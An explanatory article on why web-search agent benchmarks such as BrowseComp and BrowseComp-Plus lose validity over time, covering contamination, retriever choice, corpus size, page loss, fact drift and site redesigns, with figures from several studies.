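# Why web-search benchmarks with fixed questions and pages go stale, and how to tell familiar data from better searching

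## What does a web-search benchmark measure, and which parts of it are frozen?

A web-search benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI system finds information on the web. These systems, called search agents, are language models that repeatedly search the web, open pages and reason over them before answering. OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take a higher score to mean that the new model searches better.

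A higher score means better searching only if the test stays equally hard from one model to the next. Most benchmarks freeze something, usually the questions and accepted answers, while the web keeps changing and each generation of models trains on more recent text than the last. A score may therefore rise because models search better or because they saw more of the test material in training.

### One run, from question to grade

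Suppose a benchmark asks which lighthouse keeper published a book on seabirds in the 1920s, had a brother who played international football, and worked at a lighthouse that closed before 1970. The agent receives the question and instructions for formatting the answer. It sends a query, perhaps "lighthouse keeper seabird book 1920s", to a search tool, which returns a ranked list of results with short extracts. The agent opens a promising result and finds, say, three keepers who wrote about birds. It searches for each man's family, rules out two, checks when the third man's lighthouse closed, and gives a name.

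Hard questions take many turns of this loop. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question, while its older GPT-4.1 averaged about nine under the same set-up.

A second language model, the judge, grades the agent's final answer by comparing it with the reference answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. A judge is more practical than exact text matching because the same date or name can be written in several ways. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while *BrowseMaster* (2025), which describes a search agent of that name, used xVerify-9B for some benchmarks and GPT-4o for others. In both cases the score depends only on the final answer, so an agent that recalled the lighthouse keeper's name from training and ran two unnecessary searches scores the same as one that worked it out from forty pages.

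### BrowseComp and its scores

Much of the research on this problem starts from BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions on entertainment, science, history, politics, geography and other subjects, and agents normally answer them by searching the live web. The question writers began with a short answer, such as a person's name, and collected clues that each fit many candidates but together fit only one. Finding the answer from the clues may mean sifting through thousands of candidates, but checking it takes a few minutes.

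*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's makers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve the questions. BrowseComp's difficulty therefore depends partly on what those models had memorized and how well they could search in early 2025, and later models have memorized different information.

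*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that a typical question asks for the name of an entity that fits a set of static clues. The lighthouse question is of this type. Static clues appeal to test writers because they stay true. For example, a footballer's brother will still be his brother in ten years. But this also gives later models time to learn the facts in training.

By late 2026 the best agents were close to the top of the scale. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 launch page for that model, gives these figures:

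| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had reported about 84% for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent. A score of 91.5% leaves about 108 of the 1,266 questions unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by about nine questions. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the margin of error on a score near 91% is about 1.5 points either way, so the table does not settle the order of the top three.

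BrowseComp scores also come from different kinds of runs. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. Several copies of a model working together score higher than one. The trade magazine R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's documentation, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. The search service also affects the score. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested four models with four search providers and several limits on the number of searches. Its best combination in August 2026 was Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns, which scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%.

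Researchers with smaller budgets often run only part of the benchmark, because every search costs money. *BrowseMaster* used 200 randomly chosen questions, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* built a 120-question version. With 200 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, wide enough to hide most differences between systems with similar scores.

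### The four things a test can hold still

A benchmark designer can freeze the question, the reference answer, the pages, and the search index with its ranking.

Freezing the question gives every model the same wording, which makes scores comparable in theory but also gives the wording time to spread. A frozen reference answer records what was true, or seemed true, when someone wrote it. The pages are the documents an agent can open. On the live web, their owners edit, move and delete them, and other people publish new ones.

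The search index is less visible. A search engine looks up each query in a stored index and ranks the matches with a formula. Its operator can change both the index and the formula at any time without telling anyone, so the same query can return a different list next month even if no page has changed. Chen and colleagues object to live search in benchmarks partly because a researcher who repeats an experiment cannot tell whether the agent or the search engine caused a difference in the results.

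BrowseComp freezes its questions and reference answers, but the web pages and search rankings can change. The data set contains only the questions and answers, not the addresses of the supporting pages, so readers can't tell from it alone which pages a question writer relied on or whether those pages still exist.

Other designs divide things up differently:

| Design | Questions and reference answers | Pages | Index and ranking |
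|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions on the live web | Fixed | Change constantly | Change without notice |
| Fixed questions on a fixed corpus | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed once the tester has chosen a retriever |
| Refreshed questions on the live web | New set at intervals | Change constantly | Change without notice |
| Invented corpus | Fixed, or new for each edition | Fictional, and fixed for each edition | Fixed once the tester has chosen a retriever |

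A fixed corpus is a stored set of documents that replaces the live web, and a retriever is the software that picks documents from it in response to a query. BrowseComp-Plus, from Chen and colleagues, pairs 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a corpus of about 100,000 documents. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 refreshed questions that depend on facts no more than 90 days old when the questions were written. An invented corpus describes fictional people and events, so no model can have been trained on them beforehand.

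### What goes into a score

Whatever the benchmark's design, a single percentage score combines parametric knowledge (what a model can state from its trained weights alone), retrieval quality, reasoning over the evidence, and the effect of leaked answers.

The simplest way to detect a model's use of parametric knowledge is to ask it the questions without search tools. The share it gets right is its closed-book accuracy. *LiveBrowseComp* compares results with and without tools using pass@4, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of four tries. A related measure, avg@4, is the average accuracy over the four tries. A question answered correctly in only one of the four tries counts as 1 toward pass@4 and 1/4 toward avg@4.

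Avg@4 and pass@4 can differ widely. A model with an independent 20% chance of answering each question correctly on each try has an expected avg@4 of 20% and an expected pass@4 of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A model that always solves the same fifth of the questions, and only those, scores 20% on both. Pass@4 is more useful for testing what a model has somewhere in its memory, while avg@4 is closer to what a user who asks once would get. Because pass@4 can never be lower than avg@4 on the same runs, it isn't directly comparable to an ordinary accuracy score.

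*LiveBrowseComp* found that MiniMax M2.5 reached a pass@4 of 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools and 73.0% with search, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 ranks higher by total score, although search helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro far more. Some of that difference arises because a model that starts at 44.5% has less room to improve. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gained a larger share of the points still available to it, about 62% compared with 51%.

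Changing the retriever while keeping the same model can move a score by as much as a new model does. In the fixed corpus of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25, an older retriever that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which represents texts as lists of numbers and looks for similar meaning. The same change raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 14.3% to 36.8%.

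An agent that retrieves the right evidence must still combine it into an answer. Chen and colleagues measured recall, the share of a question's evidence documents (pages that support a step toward the answer) that an agent's searches returned. With the better retriever, Claude Opus 4 had a recall of 50.8% and GPT-4.1 had 36.9%, yet their accuracy was almost the same, at 36.1% and 35.4%. Claude Opus 4 seems to have used the evidence it found less effectively, but GPT-4.1 may instead have made up the difference from memory. We cannot tell from these figures which explanation is right.

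Developers try hardest to remove leaked answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, records a correction made a month after the release. An improved detection system had flagged three more single-agent solutions as unintended, and Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team version, the system flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents still solved eight. The correction is tiny, but it covers only the cases that the earlier checks missed and the new ones caught. It is also hard to tell how much leaks raise a score, because an agent that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it, as the eight repeat successes suggest.

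### How a test becomes familiar

Data familiarity is any advantage on a test that comes from having met its questions, facts or documents before. It can arise by four routes:

- **Leaked test items:** the model's training data contain the test's own questions or answers, which researchers call training contamination.
- **General knowledge:** the model has learned enough about the world that its knowledge happens to cover the answers, even though it never met the test.
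- **Copies found during search:** the agent comes across the question or its answer on the web while taking the test, which is search-time contamination.
- **Tuning:** developers adjust an agent to one corpus or retriever until it does well there, without a matching improvement elsewhere.

These four advantages call for different remedies. Even if a developer filters test questions out of the training data and blocks websites that host copies, a model that has read widely about lighthouses will still have an advantage. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore argues against treating the whole problem as contamination. General knowledge is also the least improper of the four, since a well-read model is useful. It becomes a problem when someone treats the score as a measure of search.

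A team can also tune its agent to a test without any leak, simply by using the same test repeatedly. BrowseComp has no separate development set, so a team that adjusts its agent until its BrowseComp score rises has no unused questions left to check the result. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* addressed this in its reduced version of the benchmark by using 60 questions for development and a different 60 for validation.

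A model's training cut-off, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, limits what it could have learned about a benchmark in training. Anthropic gives May 2025 as the cut-off for the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.6, about a month after BrowseComp came out. Claude Opus 5's cut-off is May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The newer model could have trained on an additional year of web pages, including any that discuss BrowseComp or the obscure people and events behind its answers, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

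A cut-off is also less exact than a single month suggests. Claude Opus 4.6's May 2025 cut-off applies to its public web data, but the model also trained on material from contractors, consenting users and Anthropic. *LiveBrowseComp* adds that later rounds of training can bring major news into a model within days, so it excludes world-famous events as well as old ones.

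## Why freeze the corpus, and what does freezing cost?

Researchers freeze the pages mainly because commercial search engines can return different results for the same query. DR Tulu's developers, who built an open research agent, measured this with 100 queries taken from an agent's tool calls. They sent each query to Google twice, almost at once in one test and about a week apart in another. The table shows how many results the two lists shared on average, and how many of those kept the same rank.

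| Results compared | Shared, almost at once | Same rank, almost at once | Shared, a week apart | Same rank, a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.48 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 5.64 | 6.01 | 2.93 |

After a week, four of the top ten results had changed, and almost a quarter of the queries had a different first result. More than half of that change also appeared when the two calls were made at almost the same time, so two agents run on the same afternoon may not see the same results.

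An older measurement on Microsoft's Bing covers a longer period. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023), a paper on automated fact-checking, compares sets of results by their Jaccard similarity: the number of addresses that two sets share, divided by the number of different addresses in both together. The similarity was 0.48 after a week and 0.30 after two months. (Two lists of ten that share six results have a similarity of about 0.43, so the Bing and Google figures for one week are close.)

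The fact-checker's accuracy changed much less than its search results did, presumably because different pages often contain the same fact. It was 33.0% at the start, 33.5% after a week and 29.5% after two months. But a shift of three or four points is as large as the gap between first and fourth place among the leading agents on BrowseComp.

A fixed corpus removes the variation that comes from the search engine, but not the variation from the randomness in how a language model chooses its words. When DR Tulu's developers ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, its final answers differed on 29.3% of them, and both sources contributed to the differences.

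### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues first had to find pages that support each BrowseComp answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model both the question and its answer and asked it to search the web for evidence for each clue. In the lighthouse example, o3 would be given the keeper's name and would have to find one page about the seabird book, another about the footballing brother and a third about the closure of the lighthouse.

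A program then downloaded the pages that o3 cited. Some addresses did not exist because o3 had made them up, and other pages were hard to download automatically. Chen and colleagues dropped a question if any of its pages was missing, since that could leave a clue without support.

Fourteen university students checked the remaining questions, which took more than 400 hours. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the whole question. If o3's evidence was not enough, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Agreement between students who checked the same material averaged over 80%.

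| Stage | Questions left | Questions lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | |
| o3 proposes evidence | 1,142 | 124 |
| A program downloads every cited page | 1,005 | 137 |
| People verify the evidence | 830 | 175 |

The students also labeled gold documents, the pages that contain the final answer, though not always word for word. If a question asks how many papers someone has published, a page that lists seven papers counts as gold even if the number seven never appears.

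A corpus of supporting pages alone would be too easy to search, so the team added hard negatives, pages that resemble the evidence but do not support the answer. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries. The team sent these to Google through a commercial service, received up to 100 results for each query, and downloaded the pages.

After duplicates were removed, the corpus had 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 gold documents and 76.28 negatives. Nobody could check every document against every question, so the corpus may contain useful evidence that has no label. An agent that relies on such a page can still get the answer right, but its measured recall will be too low.

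### What a fixed corpus makes possible

With the pages fixed, a tester can change one part of the system at a time. Switching the retriever from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and o3's from 49.3% to 63.5%. Both models gained about 14 points while making slightly fewer searches. Researchers can't run this comparison on the live web because they can't replace Google's retriever.

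The labeled evidence also shows how much an agent contributes by writing good queries. When Chen and colleagues gave BM25 each complete question as a single query, the top 1,000 results contained only 13.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 used the same retriever, saw only five results per search, and retrieved 61.7% of the evidence documents over about 23 searches per question.

How an agent reads pages also affects its score. In the standard set-up, agents see only the first 512 tokens of each result, a few hundred words. Adding a tool that opened whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. Testers can also delete the evidence from the corpus, as *LiveBrowseComp* did, or give the model all the evidence directly.

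Chen and colleagues first published the GPT-5 and o3 results in August 2025, and scores have risen a long way since. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the later GPT-5.4 with three harnesses, the software that runs an agent's searches and controls how much of each page the agent sees. All three harnesses searched the same index, and GPT-5.4 scored 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 70.1%, because the retriever and the judge also changed. But the best run left only about 42 of the 830 questions unsolved, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best agents.

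### DeepResearchGym

A fixed corpus can be built without starting from a set of questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service built on two existing public collections of web pages, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. An agent sends a query to the search endpoint, which matches pages by meaning and returns a ranked list. The agent then requests the text of a page from the fetch endpoint. To the agent, this works much like a commercial search service, but the pages stay the same.

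This design suits tests in which an agent writes a long report, and it lets developers train agents through very large numbers of searches. But ClueWeb22 dates from 2022 and FineWeb from 2024, and nobody chose their pages to support a particular benchmark, so testers must first check that the collection contains the answers to their questions.

### Which questions survive

BrowseComp-Plus keeps about two-thirds of the original questions. A question was kept only if o3 could propose evidence for it, a program could download every page, and people could then verify or repair the evidence, so the missing third is not a random sample. It probably includes many questions that depend on unusual file formats, interactive databases or pages that have since disappeared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus is limited to text and doesn't represent interactive pages, multimedia or PDFs that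 their software could not read.

They also warn that the corpus may favor pages that o3 finds easily. This could help o3 and perhaps other OpenAI models that search in a similar way. The published scores give only weak support for a general OpenAI advantage. GPT-5 and o3 scored highest, but GPT-4.1 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The selection was also less severe than it may sound, because o3 was given the answer and did not need to solve the question. Measuring the bias would require rebuilding the evidence with a different model and running the agents again.

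### Is a small corpus too easy?

Every page in BrowseComp-Plus is there because somebody was looking for material related to one of the questions, whereas the live web contains billions of pages unrelated to BrowseComp. A search for lighthouse keepers there will find few documents on the subject, and a good share of them may be evidence.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) moved some of the questions to ClimbMix, a collection Nvidia assembled for training language models. ClimbMix has about 553 million documents, roughly 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus, and Nvidia chose them without reference to the questions.

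The paper calls the move a projection. An AI agent breaks a question into hops, the separate facts that connect the clues to the answer, and searches ClimbMix for a document that supports each one. A second agent audits the result, a third looks for rival answers, and one of the paper's authors reviews the evidence. Outside pages are never added to make a question answerable. If ClimbMix lacks some of the evidence, the question is edited within set limits or dropped.

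The first edition, in August 2026, had 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The October edition has 80, of which 37 keep their original wording. It also has 343 questions from three other benchmarks. On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% using BM25, while two much smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 27.5% and 16.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the questions without searching, so a large part of its score may come from memory.

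Vuong and colleagues ran the same agents on the full BrowseComp-Plus and on the 57-question ClimbMix edition:

| Model | Harness | BrowseComp-Plus | ClimbMix edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenResearcher | 80.7% | 22.8% |
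| Qwen3.8-27B | CORE | 87.1% | 35.1% |

The drops range from 26 to 58 points, and the larger corpus is the most likely reason for most of the drop. Its exact effect is uncertain because the 57 questions are a selected subset and have different supporting pages in ClimbMix. With so few questions, each score in the last column also has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. But the selection should, if anything, have made the ClimbMix edition easier, since a question qualified only if an AI agent had already found all of its evidence there.

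A bigger collection contains more copies of the evidence as well as more irrelevant pages. The October edition lists about 143 relevant documents per question, compared with 6.1 in BrowseComp-Plus, partly because web pages contain copied text. So although ClimbMix is 5,500 times larger than the BrowseComp-Plus collection, relevant pages are only a little over 200 times rarer in it.

A cleaner test keeps the same questions and evidence and adds only irrelevant pages. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) uses this design, with 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and 900,000 extra pages from an educational web collection. But randomly chosen pages are weaker distractors than hard negatives, so even a million-document corpus built this way may be easier to search than the web.

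Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service. On the small corpus, it scored 70.1% with the better retriever and 55.9% with BM25. A weak retriever can make a small corpus harder to use than the live web, so a fixed-corpus score means little unless the retriever is named.

### Tuning an agent to one corpus

Some search methods work well only because the corpus is small. One of these, direct corpus interaction, lets an agent search the stored files with command-line tools, as a programmer might search a folder for a phrase. This is practical with 100,000 documents, but each scan must read the whole collection. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that the method's developers reported lower accuracy and higher costs as they added distracting documents. A high score for such a method on BrowseComp-Plus is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do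 on the web.

According to Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, some teams have also trained agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions, or on new questions generated from its questions and documents. An agent trained this way may learn which kinds of pages the corpus contains and which queries suit its retriever, even if it never sees the final test questions. To limit this in their own benchmark, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish the relevant documents for each question but withhold its breakdown into hops, and they score submitted search logs themselves.

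In one case from Vuong and colleagues' results, the ranking of two systems changed with the corpus. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenResearcher harness beat Tongyi DeepResearch by three points on BrowseComp-Plus but lost to it by more than ten on the ClimbMix edition. The second gap is 19 correct answers against 13, which could be chance, and with GPT-5.4 the two harnesses ranked in the same order on both corpora. Still, a developer who tested only on BrowseComp-Plus would have had no warning that the order might change.

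It is also unclear how well an agent trained with one retriever would work with another, a question Chen and colleagues leave open. BM25, for example, works best with short queries that use distinctive words, while a retriever that matches by meaning can handle a full description.

### From a frozen crawl to live search

Search skills that agents learn on frozen pages can also work on the live web. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained two small models entirely on ClueWeb22, through DeepResearchGym. Another model wrote the training questions from pages in the same crawl. The agents first imitated a stronger model's successful searches, then practiced by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final answer.

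For the test, the researchers replaced the frozen crawl with a live web search service and used seven established question sets. The table gives average accuracy with live search before and after training:

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.9% | 66.0% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.8% | 71.3% | 11.5 points |

The smaller model scored close to the 66.3% of ASearcher-Web-7B, an agent about four times its size whose training data included questions from some of the same benchmarks. According to Coelho and colleagues, the original DeepResearchGym work had already found that agents trained on its frozen pages could search the live web.

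These gains are large, but they come from fairly easy conditions. The seven question sets date from 2017 to 2023 and mostly cover stable facts, many of them in Wikipedia, so the live web still has the kind of page the agents trained on. On GAIA, a harder set of tasks for AI assistants, the 4B model scored only 24.8%, though this was slightly higher than the other small agents compared. The researchers also did not train a matching agent on live search, so we can't tell from their results whether the frozen crawl limited the models' performance.

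Successful training on frozen pages also doesn't prove that a frozen benchmark ranks agents correctly. Two agents could both improve on the live web after such training and still rank in a different order there than on the stored corpus.

### A corpus that ages

If a page in a frozen corpus supported the reference answer on the day of the freeze, it will still support that answer in ten years, and an agent tested then will face the same task as one tested today. But the real web will gain and lose pages in that time, and some of the stored facts will become false.

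Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues dropped a question from HotpotQA, one of the older benchmarks they projected, because its answer had changed. The question asks how many times the author of a certain book has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize. The author is Margaret Atwood and the reference answer is five, but ClimbMix contains newer pages that record another shortlisting in 2019. In a corpus from the same period as the question, five would remain correct indefinitely, and a model that remembered the 2019 shortlist and answered six would be marked wrong.

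The opposite problem arises when a question needs more recent data than the corpus contains. Another question was about monthly gasoline prices from 2020 to 2023, but the table that the researchers found in ClimbMix stopped in April 2023, so they shortened the period to 2020–2022. A fixed corpus also cannot support questions about events that happened after its pages were collected, which rules out most questions of the kind that *LiveBrowseComp* uses. Dated archives ease this problem by letting a tester choose the date at which the web is frozen.

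A benchmark's owners can also move the questions to a newer collection, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues suggest, but they must then verify every answer and piece of evidence again. Each move can also eliminate many questions. BrowseComp had 1,266 questions, of which BrowseComp-Plus kept 830 and the October ClimbMix edition kept 80, about 6% of the original set. Scores from before and after a move are not directly comparable, so developers have to run their older agents again on the new corpus.

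## What happens to fixed questions when the web changes?

BrowseComp and similar benchmarks have fixed questions and reference answers, but the web that agents search keeps changing. The table shows five ways a change on the web could affect the lighthouse question.

| Type of change | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Page loss | The history society that listed the keepers closes its website | Down |
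| Page editing | The list stays online, but an editor cuts the line about the footballing brother | Down |
| Fact drift | A historian shows that another keeper wrote the book, so the reference answer is now wrong | Down, mostly for agents that search well |
| Difficulty collapse | A newspaper profile of the keeper mentions the book, the brother and the lighthouse together | Up |
| Site redesign | The lighthouse archive moves its records behind a form that agents can't operate | Usually down |

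When a page disappears, the question that relies on it becomes harder for an agent that has to search, but the loss has less effect on a model that already knows the answer. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a 2026 competition for operating live websites. When an early version of the agent encountered a CAPTCHA, it answered from memory. As pages disappear, a benchmark may therefore measure memory more and search less.

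Fact drift can also favor memory. In *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find the next meetings of eight machine-learning conferences. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered Nashville for the computer vision conference CVPR, although the official page it cited listed Seattle. Nashville had hosted an earlier meeting, so a benchmark whose reference answer dated from before that meeting would have marked Nashville correct and Seattle wrong.

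Difficulty collapse is harder to notice because the reference answer is still right, agents still find it, and the score goes up. A researcher could measure the effect directly only by running the same agent on the same questions before and after the new page appeared.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much it helps to find a page that gives the answer directly. It tested a very simple agent that sends one query to Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without navigating the site further. The agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks from WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark that is supposed to require navigating websites. On 100 tasks from the researchers' own benchmark, it solved 22%, including about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. These shortcuts may have existed when the tasks were written, so the results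 show how much shortcuts can help but not how often new ones appear.

Site redesigns affect web agents, which click buttons and fill in forms, more than search agents, which read text. Much of the evidence on decay comes from web agents, whose tasks often involve prices, bookings and products. Those tasks probably age faster than BrowseComp's questions about subjects such as books and people's brothers.

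### Why questions with many clues are fragile

A question that depends on several pages is more vulnerable to page loss than one that depends on a single page. Suppose the evidence for a question is on six pages, close to the average of 6.1 in BrowseComp-Plus, and each page has a 95% chance of surviving each year. If pages disappear independently, the chance that all six survive the first year is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. It falls to about 54% after two years and 40% after three. The 95% is an assumption, and real rates differ between sites such as a national library's and a hobbyist's.

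BrowseComp-Plus lost 12% of the questions that reached the download stage because some of their pages couldn't be retrieved. With six pages per question, even a failure rate of about 2% per page would cause a loss that large. Because o3 had made up some of the addresses, the 2% isn't an estimate of how many pages had disappeared from the web.

The calculation is only a guide, partly because pages do not vanish independently. If all six are on one website, they may disappear together when its owner stops paying for it, and the chance that all six survive is then close to 95%. The chance is between 70% and 95% however the pages are connected.

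Substitute pages matter more. If every fact also appears on a second, equally durable page, and the two pages disappear independently, a fact is lost only when both are gone. The chance of keeping all six facts for a year is then (1 − 0.05²)⁶, or about 98.5%. An agent may also need only four or five of the facts to identify the answer. But BrowseComp's questions are meant to require hard-to-find information, and obscure facts tend to appear on fewer pages.

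### Audits of older tasks

The largest audit covered Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. For each task, Mind2Web stores the sequence of clicks and typed entries that a person used to complete it. About two years after its release, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated sequence of steps. If tasks broke at a steady rate, about 27% of those still working would have broken each year.

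The 47% includes both invalid tasks and tasks with outdated sequences. No agent can complete an invalid task, for example because the website has removed a feature the task requires. An outdated sequence may only mean that a shop has moved its size filter from a sidebar to a menu. The recorded clicks no longer work, but a person or an agent can still buy the shoes. The audit doesn't report the two groups separately, so the share of impossible tasks is below 47% by an unknown amount.

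Some benchmarks check whether an agent reached particular web addresses or page elements along the way, so an outdated sequence of steps can affect the grade. If a site changes its addresses, an agent that did everything right may fail. BrowseComp avoids this problem because it grades only the final answer.

After the audit, Xue and colleagues built a replacement benchmark called Online-Mind2Web. It has 300 tasks: 167 kept from Mind2Web, 24 that they rewrote, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones. The 47% figure describes the 2023 Mind2Web set, not this newer one.

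Han found that some reference answers had themselves gone out of date. The competition used WebRetriever, a 2026 benchmark in which an agent starts at a given website and must return a single value, such as a price index for a certain month. Han developed the agent on 100 public tasks. In 13 of them, the reference answer either no longer matched the website because the data had changed or relied on a different definition of the quantity. For example, global warming potential can be calculated over either 20 or 100 years. Since the 13 tasks include both problems, fewer than 13 answers had gone out of date.

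Another 16 websites were unreachable from Han's network. They may have worked for people elsewhere, because many sites block visitors from certain countries or visitors that look automated.

These problems affect the agent's score so much that someone who saw only the overall result could easily blame the agent for faults in the benchmark. Across all of Han's runs, the agent answered about 55 of the 100 tasks correctly at least once. That rises to about 65% if the 16 unreachable sites are excluded, and to about 77% if the 13 mismatched answers are excluded too, assuming no task belongs to both groups. These percentages are rough because Han's counts are approximate and some tasks fall into more than one category.

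Han recommends that benchmark makers store a dated screenshot of the evidence with each reference answer. The correct answer could still change, but later users could check the screenshot to tell a changed fact from an original mistake.

### The same work graded a month later

Huang and colleagues measured decay over a much shorter period. EverydayBench has 77 tasks of the kind people might give an assistant, such as finding a bag for under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Many bags could satisfy this request, so the benchmark fixes the criteria for a good answer and lets each agent choose its own bag. A judge model then opens the pages the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims about the price and other details.

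The judge reads the live version of each page, so its verdict can change after the agent has finished. To measure this, the researchers kept a set of completed work on all 77 tasks and graded it three times:

| When the judge graded the work | Mean score |
|---|---|
| At once | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The score fell by 7.6 points in a month although the agent's work had not changed. Random variation in the judge is unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers graded another fixed run five times, the scores stayed within a range of 0.74 points. The score fell by about 0.3 points a day in the first 20 days and about 0.16 a day in the last ten. Perhaps the most changeable details, such as prices and stock levels, went out of date first, but three measurements are too few to establish a pattern.

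A second experiment tested whether new runs also score lower as time passes. The researchers ran three agents, waited 30 days, ran them again, and graded each run promptly. This time scores did not decline systematically, and the three agents ranked in the same order by average score. When the researchers compared pairs of agents on individual tasks, 87.4% of the orderings were the same in both rounds.

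The results of the two experiments are consistent. An agent that searches today finds today's price and can still apply a criterion such as "under $75" to it, so only the old answers went out of date. A fixed reference answer can go out of date in the same way, because someone wrote it on one day and it has to match whatever the web contains later. If BrowseComp asked for prices, some of its answers would be wrong within a month. Its static clues should stay valid far longer, but we can't tell how much longer from a fall of 7.6 points in a month.

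The stable ranking is only partly reassuring because it comes from three agents over one month, and the gaps between them were large compared with the changes between runs. It also comes from the fresh runs, so we don't know whether the order would have stayed the same if old work had been graded late.

### Redesigned websites

On the live web, a site's design and content often change together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected an agent. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) separates the two using three websites built for the study: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each has six versions, with designs ranging from the early web to the present. The articles, products and tasks are identical in every version, so any difference in an agent's score comes from the design.

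The table gives results for one small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B. In one condition it read each page's HTML. In the other it saw screenshots with labels on the clickable elements.

| Version | Success with HTML | Success with labeled screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (early web) | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 (early web) | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| 3 (intermediate) | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 (intermediate) | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| 5 (modern) | 20.4% | 14.2% |
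| 6 (minimal) | 27.2% | 21.0% |

The score varied by 18.8 points with screenshots and 7.4 points with HTML. The oldest design was the easiest for the model to use through HTML and the hardest through screenshots. Old pages have simple code, but they may put the search box at the bottom or leave out a table of contents. So if a site went from version 1 to version 5, an agent that reads HTML would do worse and an agent that looks at screenshots would do better. A redesign can therefore change the ranking of two agents even when every question can still be answered.

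The human testers, however, scored 97.1% on every version, which suggests that the tasks stayed reasonable and that the agents were reacting to the layout.

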